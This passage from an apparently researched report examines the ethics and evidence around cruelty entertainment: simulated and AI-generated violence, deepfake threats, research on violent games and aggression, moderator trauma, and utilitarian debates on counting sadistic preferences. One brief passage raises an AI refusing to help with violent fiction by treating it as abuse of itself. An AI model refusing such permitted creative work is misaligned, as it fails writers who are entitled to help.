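The dilemma also assumes that people have these intuitions. *An empirical investigation of the Gamer's Dilemma* (Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people about imaginary games that varied in the act (murder or molestation), the victim (adult or child) and the level of realism (high or low). *Framing the Gamer's Dilemma* (Hemmingsen, 2024) reports that respondents found both acts unacceptable, and molestation more so. Fewer people therefore accept the first of Luck's three claims than he supposed.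 In most conditions the victim's age made no significant difference, while realism did. This suggests that people mainly object to sexual violation, whatever the victim's age, and that photorealistic videos will trouble them more than crude games.

People may also have intuitions that they can't justify. Hemmingsen describes several psychological explanations. One, from Tillson, is that we have seen so much simulated killing that we no longer notice what is wrong with it. On that view, the fact that millions of people enjoy violent games is not evidence that the games are fine.

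### Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association

In 2005 California banned the sale and rental of certain violent video games to anyone under 18. The law covered games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, if the game also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offended community standards and had no serious value for them. The Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

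Justice Scalia wrote that games are speech, like books and films, and that the government can't remove protection from a new kind of speech just because it thinks the speech is worthless. He relied on *Stevens*, the animal cruelty case from the year before. He also thought America had no tradition of keeping violence from children, who read about Hansel and Gretel baking a witch in her oven. California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and small effects on aggression, and the state's own expert had found effects of about the same size from cartoons.

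Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that the law was unconstitutional, but his reason was that it was too vague. He also thought the majority was too quick to treat games like books. He expected games to become far more lifelike and worried about players who act out violence instead of reading about it. Justice Breyer, dissenting, found it strange that a state could stop a shop from selling a 13-year-old a picture of a naked woman but not a game in which he tortures a woman to death.

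Alito's prediction about realism has come true, but *Brown* still makes it hard for an American government to ban generated violence that is not obscene and depicts no real person. The ruling doesn't require any company to host or generate such material. British law is stricter. A government spokesperson told The Independent that the Online Safety Act requires services to protect everyone from illegal material, including extreme sexual violence, and to protect children from a wider range of harmful material. Both duties cover AI-generated material.

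### Generated videos with real victims

Some videos that look simulated show real deaths. 404 Media's *‘Minion Gore’ Videos Use AI to Post Murder to Instagram, TikTok* describes people using the video generator Runway to make footage of actual murders look like scenes from the animated *Minions* films. The platforms removed many of these clips, but others stayed up on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X until 404 Media contacted the companies.

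These clips are real cruelty because they show a real person's death. The dead man's family has the same complaint as before, perhaps with the added insult that someone has turned him into a joke. Viewers also have a complaint because, like the audience of a staged rescue, they may not know what they are watching, and some who laugh would be horrified to find out. A platform therefore can't classify a video by its style alone. The carrots that copy an Islamic State video are closer to simulated cruelty, since nobody's death appears on screen, but relatives of the people in the original might reasonably hate the copy.

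Relatives may object even when a scene is entirely invented. eWeek's *AI-Generated Holocaust Images Flood Social Media, Causing Pain and Distorting History* quotes Shaina Brander, whose grandmother survived the Holocaust, as saying that the fabricated pictures seem to mock the loss. Many of the pictures were presumably meant to be moving, so their makers may not have had a cruel attitude.

A living person has a stronger claim over a video that uses her face. If someone generates a realistic clip of his neighbour being beaten and sends it to her, it works as a threat, although nobody has touched her. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI companies face allegations of prioritising profits over effective rightsholder-oriented guardrails* describes women receiving generated threats that combine real photographs with fabricated video and sound. If he keeps the clip to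 himself, she may never find out, but she could still have grounds to object, much as she might to a hidden camera she never discovered.

Consent helps, but people often don't know what they are consenting to. GBH's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) explains that Sora 2 let users decide whether everyone, a few friends or only they themselves could put their face in a video. The journalist Katie Notopoulos chose everyone. The programmer Simon Willison quotes her account, in which a stranger made a video of her appearing pregnant and his profile showed that it was fetish content. She had agreed to let strangers use her face, but not to make fetish content. The dead can't choose a setting. OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his family objected, but that remedy mainly helps families that a company will listen to.

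Lawmakers have concentrated on sexual images. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026) surveys the laws of several countries. England and Wales made it an offence in 2025 to create an intimate image of someone without consent, and in South Korea even watching a sexual deepfake can bring up to three years in prison. A fabricated video of a real woman being beaten with her clothes on would usually fall outside such offences. She would have to rely on other laws, such as those against threats or harassment, which may not help if nobody sent her the video.

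### Whether generated cruelty would replace real footage

The best argument for allowing generated cruelty is that it might spare real victims. If people who pay for videos of monkeys being tortured would accept generated ones, nobody would need to hurt a monkey. But generated videos might instead give people a taste for cruelty that they then satisfy with real footage.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that appeared to be child pornography. The government argued that such images encouraged the trade in real ones. Justice Kennedy replied that if the two were indistinguishable, the generated images would replace the real ones, because few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if they could use a computer instead. He was reasoning about sellers and had no data on what buyers would do.

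The answer depends on two quantities. Let s be the share of generated views that replace a view of real cruelty, and r the average number of extra real views that each generated view leads to later. For g generated views:

change in real views = g(r − s)

Suppose people watch 100,000 AI-generated clips of cruelty, and a tenth of those views replace views of real cruelty. If every twenty generated views also lead to one extra view of real cruelty, real views fall by 5,000 overall. If every five generated views lead to one extra, real views rise by 10,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured either rate.

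The motives of the five people who watched the car-park beating give some idea of s. The one who wanted excitement would probably accept a generated clip. The one who wanted to know what happened would have no use for it, and the one who enjoyed seeing a robber punished would need to believe the robber was real. The one who enjoyed the suffering itself would enjoy a generated clip less, because nobody was hurt. So generated cruelty may be least acceptable to the people whose demand for real cruelty does the most damage. Makers could pass generated clips off as real, but police could then more easily dismiss a genuine video of a killing as fake.

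A platform could measure part of this by taking adults who already watch violent clips, randomly choosing half of them to stop receiving recommendations for generated cruelty, and comparing how much real cruelty each group watches and searches for. Withholding such videos is easier to defend than showing people more of them. The experiment would miss what participants watched elsewhere. To find out whether animals benefit, investigators would need to know whether people who sell torture videos get fewer orders, and those sellers don't publish sales records.

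The existing evidence is much less direct. The rise in visits to gore sites between 2020 and 2024 came before realistic video generators were widely available, so it can't show whether generated videos replace real ones. Milton Diamond and colleagues reported in 2011 that child sexual abuse had fallen in the Czech Republic after pornography became easy to get in 1989. Their study, which some people cite as evidence of substitution, measured crimes, so it can't show whether one kind of video replaces another. The whole country also changed in 1989, including its police, which could explain the fall. For now, companies that allow or ban generated cruelty to protect real victims are guessing at the effect.

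### Cruelty towards AI systems

A user can also direct cruelty at the AI system itself. He might spend an hour insulting a chatbot, or threaten to delete it and then enjoy its pleas. Whether this cruelty is real or simulated depends on whether the system can suffer, which nobody currently knows for certain. The pleas are weak evidence of suffering, because a model trained on human writing can produce convincing ones whether or not it feels anything.

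In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its chat apps if a user is persistently abusive or keeps making harmful requests. Claude is supposed to do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to. It should not end the conversation if the user may be about to hurt themselves or someone else. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but wanted to take easy precautions in case it does. In tests before release, Claude had tended to avoid harmful tasks and had shown what the company called "apparent distress" when users pressed for harmful content.

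The precaution barely inconveniences users, who can start a new conversation as soon as one ends. If Claude can suffer, the precaution might prevent a lot of suffering across millions of conversations. But developers can train a model to express distress or to stay cheerful under abuse, so a company that relied only on its model's responses could remove the signs of suffering without finding out whether the model had ever suffered. Some critics also worry that such measures encourage people to believe that chatbots have feelings, and to care less about beings that certainly do.

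Kant's argument that cruelty to animals makes people crueller to each other applies here even if no AI system can feel anything. At a workshop in 2013, the robot ethicist Kate Darling gave people toy robot dinosaurs to play with, then asked them to smash the toys. They refused until the organisers threatened to destroy all the robots unless somebody destroyed one, and a man took a hatchet to his. Their reluctance suggests that people respond to a machine that seems to suffer somewhat as they would to an animal, but it doesn't show that attacking the robot made the man crueller.

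Tormenting a chatbot differs from asking it to help write a torture scene for a novel, where the victim is a fictional character. A model that treated every violent story as abuse of itself would fail novelists without protecting anyone.

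## Whether watching cruelty changes the viewer

Kant's argument depends on the claim that practising cruelty on something that can't suffer makes people worse towards those who can. Psychologists have looked for such changes since the early years of television, mostly by studying fictional violence.

People who worry about cruel entertainment may fear any of four changes in viewers. Viewers might become more aggressive, become frightened or distressed, come to want stronger material, or respond less to other people's suffering, which psychologists call desensitisation. One of these changes can happen without the others. Surgeons get used to blood without becoming violent, and someone who has nightmares about a video has not become indifferent to it.

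Researchers have studied four possible effects of watching cruelty very unevenly. Hundreds of studies measure aggression, nearly all using games, films or television. Fewer measure desensitisation. Most evidence on distress comes from footage of real events, and hardly anyone has tested whether watching cruelty makes people want more of it.

### Aggression: a long dispute about a small number

Researchers look for a link between violent games and aggression in three main ways. In an experiment, they give some people a violent game and others a peaceful one, then measure aggression minutes later. In a one-off survey, they ask people what they play and how they behave. In a longitudinal study, they measure the same people at least twice and check whether those who played violent games became more aggressive than their earlier behaviour would predict. They usually report the result as a correlation,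 r, or a similar statistic, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Craig Anderson and his colleagues combined all three kinds of study in *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010). They found correlations of about 0.2 between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour, and concluded that the games increase aggression and reduce empathy. Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn replied in *Much Ado About Nothing* that other meta-analyses, which used measures closer to serious aggression, had found little effect.

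Aggression is particularly hard to measure in the laboratory. Researchers can't let students fight, so they often use a version of the noise-blasting game that Buckels and colleagues used. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) reports that researchers had used this game in more than 125 papers and scored it in more than 155 ways. A researcher who tries several scores and reports the one that shows an effect will sometimes report an effect that isn't there, even with honest intentions.

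In 2017 Joseph Hilgard and two colleagues re-analysed Anderson's data and concluded that experiments with disappointing results had often gone unpublished. Anderson's estimate for the short-term effect on aggressive behaviour was 0.21, and Hilgard's corrected estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.15. If the true effect were 0.08, an experiment would need about 960 participants to detect it reliably. Most of the experiments Anderson's team had rated as the best had fewer than 140. Anderson and two co-authors accepted that selective publishing had distorted the evidence, but thought it had exaggerated the effect only modestly.

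Hilgard did not dispute the longitudinal studies, which are more relevant to lasting change. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 of them, with over 17,000 participants followed for between three months and four years. The effect of violent games on later physical aggression was 0.106 after adjusting for participants' initial aggression, and 0.078 after also adjusting for every other factor the studies measured.

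Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, examined 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found an average effect of 0.059. They had decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to matter, a limit they admit is debatable. One reviewer wanted 0.04 and another wanted 0.2. They gave each study a point for each of six good practices, such as using a standard measure of aggression, or using official ratings of a game's violence instead of the players' own. The ten studies with at least three points had an average effect of 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. Effects were slightly smaller in studies that followed people for longer, although they should be larger if the harm builds up over time.

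Ferguson is not a neutral judge. He has argued against game effects for years, and he led both studies in this sample that registered their analysis in advance. But careless measurement normally adds noise that hides real effects, and this effect shrank when the measurement improved, which counts against it. Anderson's side could reply that some of the better measures come from clinics, where doctors look for serious misconduct, and may miss the milder aggression that games might cause.

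In 2019 the statisticians Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele tried to reconcile the rival meta-analyses. These had mostly disagreed about whether the average effect was statistically significant, so Mathur and VanderWeele looked at how the effects varied from one study to another. They concluded that the meta-analyses all agreed that violent games increase aggression in the vast majority of settings, but almost always by very little. Drummond and Sauer objected in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence that violent video game content* that this conclusion assumes the meta-analyses are equally sound. If the same weak studies push every average upwards, the averages will agree but all be too high.

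### What a correlation of 0.08 means

Assume that Prescott's figure, rounded to 0.08, is correct and that violent games cause all of it. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in aggression between people that goes with differences in violent play:

0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, or 0.64%

The other 99.36% goes with everything else, from upbringing to errors in the questionnaire.

The figure means that a person who plays violent games one standard deviation more becomes 0.08 standard deviations more aggressive. Among the British teenagers Przybylski and Weinstein surveyed, one standard deviation was about 2.3 hours of violent games a day. If a hundred teenagers were ranked by aggression, a boy in the middle who added 2.3 hours a day would move up about three places, a change his parents probably wouldn't notice.

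Now suppose a hundred million people make the same change, and the most aggressive 1% of them beforehand count as "highly aggressive". If aggression follows a bell curve, the threshold for this group is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. When everyone moves up by 0.08 standard deviations, the threshold is only 2.25 above the new average, and about 1.23% of people are beyond it. The group grows from 1,000,000 to about 1,234,000. The table repeats the calculation for the lower estimates.

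| Estimate | Share of differences explained | Places moved by the boy in the middle | Extra highly aggressive people per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (Prescott and colleagues) | 0.64% | 3.2 | 234,000 |
| 0.059 (Drummond and colleagues, all samples) | 0.35% | 2.4 | 168,000 |
| 0.012 (Drummond and colleagues, better studies) | 0.01% | 0.5 | 32,000 |

Ferguson argued in Scientific American that an effect of 0.08 is so small that it is essentially meaningless, while Mathur and VanderWeele think that small effects can matter a great deal when millions of people play. The first column of results supports Ferguson and the last supports Mathur and VanderWeele, though both columns come from the same numbers. But multiplying a doubtful estimate by a hundred million doesn't make it more reliable. If most of the 0.08 comes from flawed studies, the figure of 234,000 people is far too high.

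"Highly aggressive" here also means a high score on a measure that may count shoving a classmate as aggression. The American Psychological Association's 2015 task force linked violent games to aggression, but according to *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*, the association did not link them to violent crime.

### Newer studies and old disagreements

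Przybylski and Weinstein registered their analysis in advance to limit the choices they could make after seeing the data. They then surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. The teenagers named the games they had been playing, a coder looked up the official ratings, and parents or other carers reported on behaviour such as fighting and bullying. Teenagers who played more violent games were no more aggressive.

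In 2025 other researchers re-analysed the same data for *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* and did find a link, after scoring the games differently and removing statistical controls they thought inappropriate. Przybylski and Weinstein had measured each teenager's general tendency to be aggressive. Controlling for that tendency hides a real effect if games make teenagers more aggressive in general, but leaving it out creates a false one if aggressive teenagers choose violent games. A survey taken at a single time can't show which is happening.

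Random assignment avoids the problem. *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (Kühn, Kugler and colleagues, 2018) assigned adults who rarely played games to play *Grand Theft Auto V*, *The Sims 3* or nothing for eight weeks, and 77 finished. The *Grand Theft Auto V* group played for 35 hours on average. The researchers tested everyone before the eight weeks, at least a day after the last session, and two months later. They found no significant change across 52 measures, including aggression and empathy.

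This trial is good evidence against a large effect in adults, but only 25 people in the violent-game group finished it. A correlation of 0.08 equals a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations between two equal groups, and detecting that would take several hundred people in each. Players of *Grand Theft Auto V* can also spend much of their time driving around instead of fighting. Johannes and colleagues (2022) had a much larger sample and used game companies' records instead of players' memories. Over six weeks, they found virtually no relationship between time spent on two online shooting games and aggressive feelings.

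Violent media may affect children differently from adults. *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression*, a 2006 meta-analysis covering television, films, games and comics, found larger short-term effects in adults but larger long-term effects in children. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior*, published in 2025, found that boys who had watched violent television before starting school, according to their parents, described themselves as more physically aggressive eleven years later. The researchers adjusted for other differences between families, but parents who let a four-year-old watch violence may differ from other parents in ways the study did not measure.

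A recent dispute concerns a study in which David Lacko and his colleagues followed Czech pupils for two years from the age of 11. Teng and Bushman re-analysed the data in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026) and found that pupils who played more violent games than other pupils were more aggressive. But when pupils played more violent games than they usually did, they later became slightly less aggressive. The first result could arise because aggressive children like violent games. The second is closer to a test of cause and effect, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if the games did harm.

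Teng and Bushman suggest that the damage may have built up before the study began. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, reply that older pupils should then show more damage than younger ones, but they don't. They add that a theory can't be tested if rises, falls and no change all count as support for it. That criticism of the theory's defenders seems fair, but it doesn't prove that games are harmless.

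### Violent films and crime on the same evening

In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), the economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna compared American crime records from 1995 to 2004 with daily audiences for violent films. For every extra million people who saw a violent film on a given day, violent crime fell by 1.1 to 1.3% between six in the evening and midnight, and by more between midnight and six in the morning.

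Assaults fall during the evening because people watching a film can't get into fights elsewhere. They also fall in the small hours, after the film has ended. Dahl and DellaVigna argue that this is because violent films attract people who are prone to violence and who would otherwise have spent the evening drinking. They estimate that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

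Some players of violent games would say instead that violence lets them vent their anger. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* argues that players feel better after a game and mistake their improved mood for a drop in aggression. Venting isn't needed to explain the crime figures. A comedy that kept the same men sober would presumably reduce crime just as much, while violent clips on a phone might reduce it less, since people can watch them in the bar.

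Violent films could reduce violence on the night people watch them and still increase it over the years. Dahl and DellaVigna compared days with large and small audiences for violent films. If years of such films had made people slightly more violent every day of the week, the increase would be present on both kinds of day and the comparison would miss it. They found no rise in violence in the three weeks after a violent film, but their method couldn't measure effects much later than that.

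### From violent games to cruelty watched for its own sake

In most of these studies, the violence was part of a story or a contest, and the players may have paid no attention to anyone's pain. If violence changes people by teaching them to enjoy suffering, studies of ordinary games could miss the change. But viewers should be affected less than players if the change comes from practising violent acts. Nobody knows which explanation is closer to the truth, so the effects of cruelty entertainment could be larger or smaller than the small effects found in game research.

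A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If violent material raised aggression by half a standard deviation in one person in fifty and did nothing to the rest, the average would rise by 0.01 standard deviations, about what Drummond and colleagues found in the better studies. People who already enjoy others' suffering are the obvious candidates for such a minority, and the most likely to look for cruelty entertainment. Researchers would have to study them separately, but could not ethically assign them at random to watch months of torture videos.

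Surveys link seeing real violence with aggression but don't show why the link exists. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Posting, protests and polarisation* reports that, in the charity's 2025 survey of teenagers, 16% of those who had seen real violence on social media in the past year said they had committed violence themselves, compared with 13% of all the teenagers. Since 70% had seen such violence, the figure for those who hadn't must be about 6%. That is a big difference, but some of it could arise because teenagers who get into fights also have friends who film fights.

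Jon Yates, who runs the Youth Endowment Fund, writes in the charity's *Social Media and Violence Amongst Young People* that there is no categorical evidence that social media causes violence, though he thinks it probably does. One of his reasons is that violent teenagers most often say somebody provoked them, and much of this provocation happens online. An insult posted to start a fight can cause violence even if nobody enjoys watching violence. Yates adds that because violence is rare, a proper test would mean randomly limiting many people's access to social media.

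### What attackers' viewing histories can show

Investigators often find that an attacker had watched gore. ASIS lists several cases from the VOX-Pol report, including that of the suspect in a 2022 shooting in Highland Park, Illinois, who had spent time in online gore communities. The 15-year-old who attacked a school in Madison, Wisconsin, in 2024 had apparently commented on videos on a gore site. British police said that Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three children in Southport, had watched videos of murder and genocide beforehand.

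These cases sound alarming partly because nobody checks what people who don't attack anyone have watched. More than a third of the Canadian teenagers had seen a murder online, so it isn't unusual for an attacker to have seen one. Regularly visiting gore sites is less common, so a history of it is more informative.

In an invented example, a country has four million young men, 5% of whom regularly visit gore sites. Ten of the four million commit a serious attack in a given year, and investigators find that five of the ten were regular visitors.

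| | Regular visitors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Young men | 200,000 | 3,800,000 |
| Attackers | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of attacking | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 760,000 |

The visitors are nineteen times as likely to attack, which is useful for detectives to know. But 39,999 out of every 40,000 visitors attack nobody, so police who treated each one as a suspect would waste nearly all their time. The nineteenfold difference also doesn't show that gore causes attacks. A young man who already fantasises about killing has an obvious reason to watch it, and might have attacked someone even if he had never seen it.

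In some cases there is better evidence of a video's influence than a browsing history. The man who murdered ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 wrote that the Christchurch attacker's video had started his radicalization, and he streamed his own attack as the Christchurch attacker had. Killers can be wrong about their own motives, but the copying is hard to explain without some influence from the original. Because that video was propaganda that made its maker a hero to some viewers, the case is much weaker evidence about the effects of watching footage of an industrial accident.

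### Getting used to suffering

Desensitisation can mean that a viewer's body reacts less to violent images, or that the viewer cares less about people who are hurt. A weaker physical reaction is common in any job that involves injuries and can be useful, since it can help a paramedic stay calm enough to treat a patient. Caring less would be a much stronger reason for concern.

Nicholas Carnagey, Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman tested in 2007 whether violent games desensitize players to real violence. They had 257 students play a violent or non-violent game for twenty minutes, then watch ten minutes of real violence, including shootings and prison fights. Those who had played the violent game had lower heart rates and sweated less during the footage. The result is unusually relevant because the game was fiction and the footage was real, but the researchers measured only the next few minutes.

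In a 2009 paper called *Comfortably Numb*, Bushman and Anderson tested whether watching violence makes people slower to help someone in pain. Outside a cinema, a young woman with an injured ankle dropped her crutches and struggled to pick them up, while a researcher timed how long people took to help. People leaving a violent film took longer than people leaving a family film. Less helpful people might simply choose violent films, so the researchers also staged the scene before the films began. The two audiences were then about equally quick to help, which suggests that the violent film caused the delay. The delay was only a few seconds, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

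Longer studies have generally not found lasting effects. In a 2023 study by Lukas Lengersdorff and colleagues, 89 young men played a version of *Grand Theft Auto V* for seven hours over two weeks. Some killed characters, and others photographed them instead. Brain scans and ratings afterwards showed no sign that the killing had reduced players' empathy for someone in pain. The trial by Kühn and colleagues found no loss of empathy either. *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing* (Ubaradka and Khanganba, 2025) reports that habitual viewers and players of violent media process emotional faces normally, although a person can recognise fear without caring about it.

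Researchers again disagree about the Czech data. Teng and Bushman found that playing more violent games than usual was followed by a drop in cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) but not in affective empathy (sharing those feelings). Lacko and colleagues report that the drop disappears in a version of the model that fits better by Teng and Bushman's own criteria. Experiments therefore provide some support for short-term numbing but very little for lasting indifference. But these trials tested a few hours of game violence, which may be a poor guide to the effects of spending years watching real people die.

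### Fear and distress

The evidence that footage can distress people is much stronger, and some of it is experimental. Psychologists who study trauma routinely show volunteers unpleasant films to give them a mild, temporary version of its symptoms. In a 2009 study by Emily Holmes and colleagues, 40 people watched a twelve-minute film that included real injuries and deaths, then kept a diary for a week. They had involuntary flashbacks to scenes from the film, so the film must have caused them. The half who played *Tetris* for ten minutes, starting half an hour after the film, had fewer flashbacks than the others.

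Lasting harm from watching the news is harder to show. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Alison Holman and her colleagues surveyed 4,675 American adults. Those who had followed the bombing for six or more hours a day in the following week reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the scene. The researchers adjusted for earlier mental health problems, but frightened people may also watch more news. Holman's later work found that viewing increased distress and distress increased viewing. People who watched the Islamic State's beheading videos were also more fearful both before and after watching.

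Content moderators, who review posts that users or software have flagged, watch far more real cruelty than almost anyone else. They also have less choice about what they watch, since they can't scroll past a killing and may have a quota to meet. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. In 2024 lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Kenya filed medical reports in which a psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder.

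People who sue are likely to be among the worst affected, so these cases can't show how common the harm is. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed about 200 moderators for a study published in 2024, and found that those who saw distressing material more often had more psychological distress and more symptoms of trauma. Supportive colleagues seemed to help. The survey may have missed the worst affected, because moderators who couldn't bear the job had probably left it. Low pay and insecure work may also have contributed to the distress. Still, the findings fit the laboratory experiments, in which films produced the same kind of symptoms.

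An ordinary viewer sees much less violent footage than a content moderator and can stop watching, so most people who come across one killing in a feed will probably recover quickly. The risk falls mainly on people who see a lot of this footage and on those who never meant to see any. Someone who seeks out gore and enjoys it may be at lower risk of distress than a moderator who hates watching it, but hardly any studies have followed people who seek it out over time.

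### A taste for stronger material

The idea that viewers need ever stronger material is similar to the idea of drug tolerance. If a person watches for excitement and his body reacts less each time, he will need something more extreme for the same excitement. This reasoning applies to only some viewers. Someone who watched a beheading out of curiosity has no need to see a worse one, and someone who has lost the thrill may get bored and do something else. Alypius's appetite for the arena did grow, but Augustine would have had little reason to write about a man who lost interest.

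The closest direct test comes from research on pornography. In a study published in 2019, Ivan Landripet and colleagues repeatedly surveyed roughly 250 teenage boys in Croatia about what they preferred to watch. If the tolerance theory were right, the boys' taste for violent and coercive material should have grown with use. It declined over the study, and changes in how much pornography they used did not predict changes in it. The boys may have understated a preference that embarrassed them, and a taste for violent pornography is not the same as a taste for gore.

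A person's viewing record is poor evidence of a growing appetite for cruelty, because a recommender may be supplying stronger material whether or not he wants it. Researchers could distinguish appetite from the recommender's influence with a version of Oosterwijk's picture test. They would randomly assign adults who already watch violent clips to see many or few for a month, then let everyone choose between mild and severe clips from written descriptions. If those who had seen many clips chose severe ones more often than the others did, their appetite would have grown.

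## Whether a desire to see suffering should count

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found some adults whose taste for cruelty was strong but did not grow or make them dangerous. A system meant to give people what they want would still have to decide what to do about that taste. It is an antisocial preference, a desire for someone else to suffer or be worse off. Nearly everybody agrees that a victim's pain counts against cruel material. It is less obvious whether viewers' enjoyment counts in its favour. If each viewer's enjoyment counts even slightly, a large enough audience can add up to a very strong reason to provide the material.

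### Pleasure in real and imaginary pain

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, and Jeremy Bentham, who founded the school, made no exception for cruel pleasures. In a note to his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he considers a man who enjoys the thought of his enemy's pain. He calls this a "wretched pleasure" and says it must be "impure", his word for a pleasure that tends to bring pain after it. But Bentham thinks it is as good as any other pleasure of the same strength until the bad consequences arrive. On this view, a bear-baiting crowd's enjoyment is bad only because it leads people to harm bears.

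G. E. Moore argued in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that cruelty is bad in itself and not only because of its effects. He asked readers to imagine a universe of minds wholly occupied with cruelty, with no hope of ever thinking about anything else, and thought it would be worse than an empty one. He gave two reasons for thinking that we dislike more about this universe than the victims' pain. Things seem to get worse if the onlookers enjoy the same amount of pain more, and cruelty seemed to him just as odious when the pain is "purely imaginary".

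The philosopher J. J. C. Smart took Bentham's side in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He imagined a universe whose only conscious being falsely believes that others exist and are in agony, and is delighted. Smart thought this universe better than an empty one, and better than one whose only inhabitant has the same false beliefs and grieves. His reason was that the deluded sadist is happy and has nobody to hurt.

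Smart admitted that it is hard not to find the deluded sadist repugnant, but he attributed this reaction to conditioning. If we had received an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, we would now find cheese disgusting. In our world sadists almost always do harm, so we have learned to recoil from sadism even in an imaginary case where it does none. This explanation also weakens Moore's point about greater enjoyment, since in ordinary life a man who enjoys pain more is probably more dangerous. But it doesn't prove Moore wrong, because people can also acquire correct moral beliefs by conditioning.

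Smart didn't argue the point further because he thought the effects of sadism give us enough reason to condemn it in every actual case. Generated video makes this less certain. Someone who enjoys a generated torture clip because he thinks it is real is deluded in the way Smart described. He does live among other people, so he might hurt one of them. But research on fictional violence has found at most small average effects on aggression, and nobody has measured whether generated cruelty increases demand for real footage. If the effects are negligible, Smart and Moore would disagree about whether giving him the clip does any good.

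A viewer who knows the clip is generated fits the case less well, and is more like a player in the gamer's dilemma. Moore's remark about imaginary pain applies to him if he pictures a woman in agony and enjoys that, but not if he enjoys the shock or the special effects.

Intuitions about a universe with one inhabitant are too weak as evidence to settle this dispute. But even if Bentham and Smart are right, pleasure in cruelty is worth no more than equal pleasure in a comedy, so a system loses nothing by offering the same viewer something else they would enjoy as much.

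### Leaving some preferences out

Many later utilitarians replaced pleasure with the satisfaction of preferences. One of them was the economist John Harsanyi, whose essay on the subject is reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). Harsanyi thought that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for that person. But he distinguished "manifest" preferences, which we observe in behaviour, from "true" ones, which the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. The two kinds are close to what this report calls revealed and reflective preferences.

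Correcting people's preferences in this way would remove some demand for cruelty. The audience for staged rescues, for example, would lose interest on learning that the kitten had been put in danger deliberately. But a calm and well-informed person can still want to watch somebody suffer. Harsanyi accepted this, and therefore excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his measure of social utility even when they are a person's true preferences. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. The sadist still belongs to the moral community, so his other wishes, such as those for food and company, count as much as anyone's.

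The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences". In an essay of that name, reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), he compares two ways to stop nasty preferences from producing nasty decisions. An output filter removes certain options regardless of what people want, as a constitutional right does. An input filter excludes certain preferences before anyone adds them up.

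Goodin argues that output filters are not enough, because counting a degrading preference already shows disrespect. A platform's staff might weigh a woman's humiliation against the fun a million people had watching it, then remove the video because of a rule against humiliation. She would get the result she wanted, but she could reasonably resent that the staff counted the viewers' fun at all.

Goodin also looks to people's other preferences for reasons to launder a preference. Some people wish they didn't enjoy cruelty, so ignoring the enjoyment respects what they want on reflection. Others might agree to give up their hostile wishes if everyone else did the same, since each of them could be the next target. These reasons work for many people, but not for a contented sadist who is too powerful to fear anyone. Such an agreement wouldn't protect animals either, because a monkey has no hostile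 wishes to give up in exchange. Goodin concedes something similar about minorities whose cooperation the majority will never need. He thinks only moral principle can explain why a majority would protect them.

### The arithmetic of a large audience

The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes up the problem for AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences, a principle he repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Since people care about one another, such a machine has to consider how one person's welfare affects another's satisfaction. Russell describes this for two people, Alice and Bob. For any number of people, the formula is:

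Uᵢ = wᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼwⱼ

Here wᵢ is person i's own welfare, and cᵢⱼ is how much i cares about the welfare of another person, j. The sum covers everyone except i. If cᵢⱼ is 0.5, i gains half a unit when j gains one. If cᵢⱼ is zero, i is indifferent to j. If cᵢⱼ is negative, i gains when j loses, which Russell calls "negative altruism".

Suppose a machine tries to maximise the total of everyone's U, and it can show a video whose making costs one victim 500 units of welfare. A million people would enjoy her suffering, each with a c of −0.000002. Each of them gains:

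−0.000002 × −500 = 0.001

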